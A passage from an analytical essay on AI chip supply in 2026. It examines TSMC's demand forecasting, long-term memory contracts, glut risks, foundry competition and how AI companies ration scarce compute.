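TSMC doesn't simply add up its customers' forecasts. Wei said in July that he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three AI companies each honestly expect to win half the market, their combined orders will be 50% too high.

TSMC makes its own estimate of demand and checks that customers are building data centres fast enough to use the chips. By October it had sent teams to the United States to inspect construction sites and power supplies. 박 reports that TSMC also considers its customers' finances, and that its estimate of demand still exceeded supply.

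TSMC responded slowly to a visible shortage. One analyst on the January call said that TSMC had been short of capacity for its AI customers since 2024, a year in which it cut its capital expenditure. A chipmaker that has seen shortages turn into gluts has good reason to question how long a new shortage will last.

There is better evidence that use influenced the larger budget of July 2026. TSMC attributed the increase partly to "the newly emerging agentic AI market", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. That spring, it had become clear how much compute these systems could use. But Wei also forecast very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether it would dip before then. Use probably made this forecast more credible to TSMC, and the forecast justified fabs that will open in 2028.

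### Contracts and deposits

Memory makers have done more than TSMC to make customers share the risk. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Chris Bryant reports that Micron has agreements of about five years covering at least $100 billion of sales. Samsung has indicated it might reserve up to 70% of its capacity for customers with long-term contracts. Customers usually back these contracts with deposits or financial guarantees, so leaving them is expensive.

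The protection varies a lot between companies. Micron's agreements are worth about $20 billion a year, or 12% of its annualized sales in mid-2026. They may cover a larger share of its output, since prices were exceptionally high at the time. According to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a compilation of company filings by the data firm SEC-API.io, the flash storage maker SanDisk has contracts with eight customers worth at least $93.9 billion at the lowest agreed prices. That is more than four times SanDisk's sales in its latest financial year.

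A long-term contract adds capacity only if the supplier builds more because of it. If a cloud company reserves memory that an existing fab was going to make anyway, it only takes that memory from another buyer. Comfort Systems USA, which installs electrical and cooling systems, is an example of a supplier expanding to meet orders. It is enlarging its factories for "current customers and existing orders rather than speculative demand". SK Hynix has raised $26.5 billion for new capacity and has about ten named long-term customers, which suggests that contracts also lead to expansion in memory but doesn't prove it.

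Nvidia has taken on some of the risk. Its binding commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly because it was buying memory. Its customers have kept more freedom to cut back. Bryant reports that cloud companies avoid buying too many processors in advance where they can, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in July that the company could slow such purchases if demand weakened. Nvidia could then be left paying for memory it no longer needed.

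Cloud companies have still committed to spend more than $2.5 trillion, by Bryant's count. That total includes leases that have not started and equipment and services they have agreed to buy, and not all of it is for AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $707 billion of commitments lasting more than a year, about $475 billion more than in the previous quarter. Some of this money reserves future production capacity.

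TSMC doesn't need customers' money to pay for construction. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure was less than half the cash its business generated, and it had about $126 billion in cash and securities. An advance payment would matter to TSMC mainly because TSMC could keep the money if the customer didn't buy the chips. The industry already uses small payments of this kind. For example, Marvell, a chip designer, has paid its suppliers $870 million in deposits to reserve wafers and substrates, the boards on which manufacturers mount chips.

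Using available hardware sooner can also affect investment by helping AI companies provide guarantees of payment. Google is rich enough to order chips based on a forecast, but a younger company has to convince others that it can pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Anthropic can promise years of lease payments, but lenders have little history for judging that promise. Google and the chip company Broadcom help Anthropic address this problem. Revenue from earlier use could therefore let Anthropic sign larger contracts sooner, even if everyone already expected AI demand to grow.

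So far these arrangements have paid for data centres more often than fabs. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes how cloud companies set up separate ventures that borrow to build data centres, and support them with guarantees, long leases and promises to buy capacity. A lender can take over a finished data centre if the tenant stops paying. A fab's owner gets this kind of protection only if the customer's promise also covers wafers.

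### Memory gluts and the turbine bust

Memory makers want contracts because their industry regularly swings between shortage and glut. Suppose demand is 10% higher than supply, and three companies each build enough capacity to fill the whole gap. When the fabs open two years later, supply has grown 30% and exceeds demand by 18%. Prices fall sharply, since a fab costs nearly as much to own when idle as when busy.

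The large memory makers lost money in 2023, during the last downturn, and cut their investment. Kandek (2026), summarising Dylan Patel's interview, lists this underinvestment as one reason for the present shortage. Contract prices for ordinary memory roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, but the volume Micron sold grew by only a few per cent. SK Hynix's chief executive expects the worst shortage in the industry's history in 2027.

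Early AI use could cause the same problem if it leads suppliers to build too much at once. The resulting glut would make chips cheaper for a while, but suppliers might then stop building for several years. In the worked model, the fast path lost its entire lead when it alone went through a long enough bust.

Gas turbine makers have had a similar experience. Around 2000, American power companies ordered far more turbines than usual, but the boom collapsed within a few years and left manufacturers with too much capacity. By July 2026, GE Vernova, the largest American maker, was mostly sold out through 2030 and was taking orders for 2031, at prices about 20% higher than in late 2025. Only about a fifth of its demand comes from data centres, so AI companies would have to pay for a large part of any expansion themselves or rely on other buyers to keep ordering.

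### Competition from Intel and Samsung

Wei's comments give Thompson's argument some support. He said in July that TSMC considers competition whenever it plans capacity, and in October that the company did not intend to leave business to others. But he does not seem to expect customers to leave soon. He said that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". Customers need two or three years to learn to use an advanced process and another one or two to reach high volume. A designer that wants large numbers of chips from Intel in 2029 had to start by about 2026.

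Analysts told TSMC that several American companies were talking to Samsung and Intel. Talks are much weaker evidence than orders, and Intel was poorly placed to accept a large order quickly. Its finance chief described one of the most severe supply constraints in the company's history, affecting its most advanced chips and its purchases of wafers and memory.

The clearest shift is in packaging, where some Google and Amazon chips will use Intel's technology. Wei welcomed this. TSMC's packaging lines were full enough to limit its customers' growth, so extra packaging at Intel would let TSMC sell more wafers. This increases the supply of AI chips but puts little pressure on TSMC to build more fabs.

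A customer-owned fab could have a larger effect. In October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk. Wei said that various arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate the factory. If Musk's companies paid for the fab and TSMC ran it, Musk's companies would bear most of the loss from weak demand, and TSMC would have far less to be nervous about. The two sides had not reached an agreement.

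### Whether scarcity pays

A dominant foundry may also hold back because new capacity lowers the price of what it already makes, as in the last row of the table. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that price rises in recent years had only just covered higher costs. He gave high utilisation (keeping the fabs nearly full) as the first reason for TSMC's profitability and credited it partly to disciplined capacity planning. In the second quarter, TSMC kept 67.7% of its revenue after production costs.

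TSMC's bargaining power has grown with the shortage. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain saw the company's growing willingness to use that power as the main message of its October earnings call.

But there is little sign that TSMC is creating a shortage on purpose. It is adding three more N3 fabs even though the process had already reached its planned capacity, and it is converting older equipment to make more N3 wafers. A long shortage could also hurt TSMC by giving its customers a reason to help Samsung and Intel, as one analyst suggested on the July call.

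TSMC could also charge much more. Wei said that he would not suddenly raise prices fourfold or fivefold because his customers could not survive it. This restraint helps customers now but may slow expansion. If higher prices raised the gain from the fab in the example from $15 billion to $30 billion, the foundry would build at a probability of 40% instead of 57%. Customers who want more fabs might therefore do better to offer higher prices, if they commit to paying them after the fab opens.

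### Doing more with fewer chips

AI companies that cannot get more chips have to use the ones they have more carefully. According to Scientific American, Anthropic began giving users a smaller model by default, Claude Sonnet, which is cheaper to run but less capable. This change and OpenAI's closure of Sora were ways to ration compute, not better algorithms.

Albergotti thinks the shortage could lead to breakthroughs too, because limited resources force companies to concentrate on their best ideas. If so, using up the overhang would make some software progress happen sooner, and that gain could last even if chipmakers built no more fabs. But Albergotti doesn't give an example of such a breakthrough, and a shortage also leaves researchers with fewer chips for experiments.

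Making AI more efficient can raise or lower demand for chips. If a company halves the compute needed for each answer and customers then ask for three times as many answers, it needs 50% more chips. If they ask for only 50% more answers, it needs 25% fewer chips. Wei told investors in October that he expected efficient open models to make AI easier to adopt and increase demand for advanced chips.

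While the shortage lasts, companies can give any chips they free up to customers who are already waiting, so they have little reason to order fewer. The risk of fewer orders is greater for a fab that opens in 2028, when the queue may be gone. In the example, the foundry built when its estimate of p reached 62%. If it lowered that estimate to 55% because it feared that better software would reduce the need for chips, it would cancel the fab.
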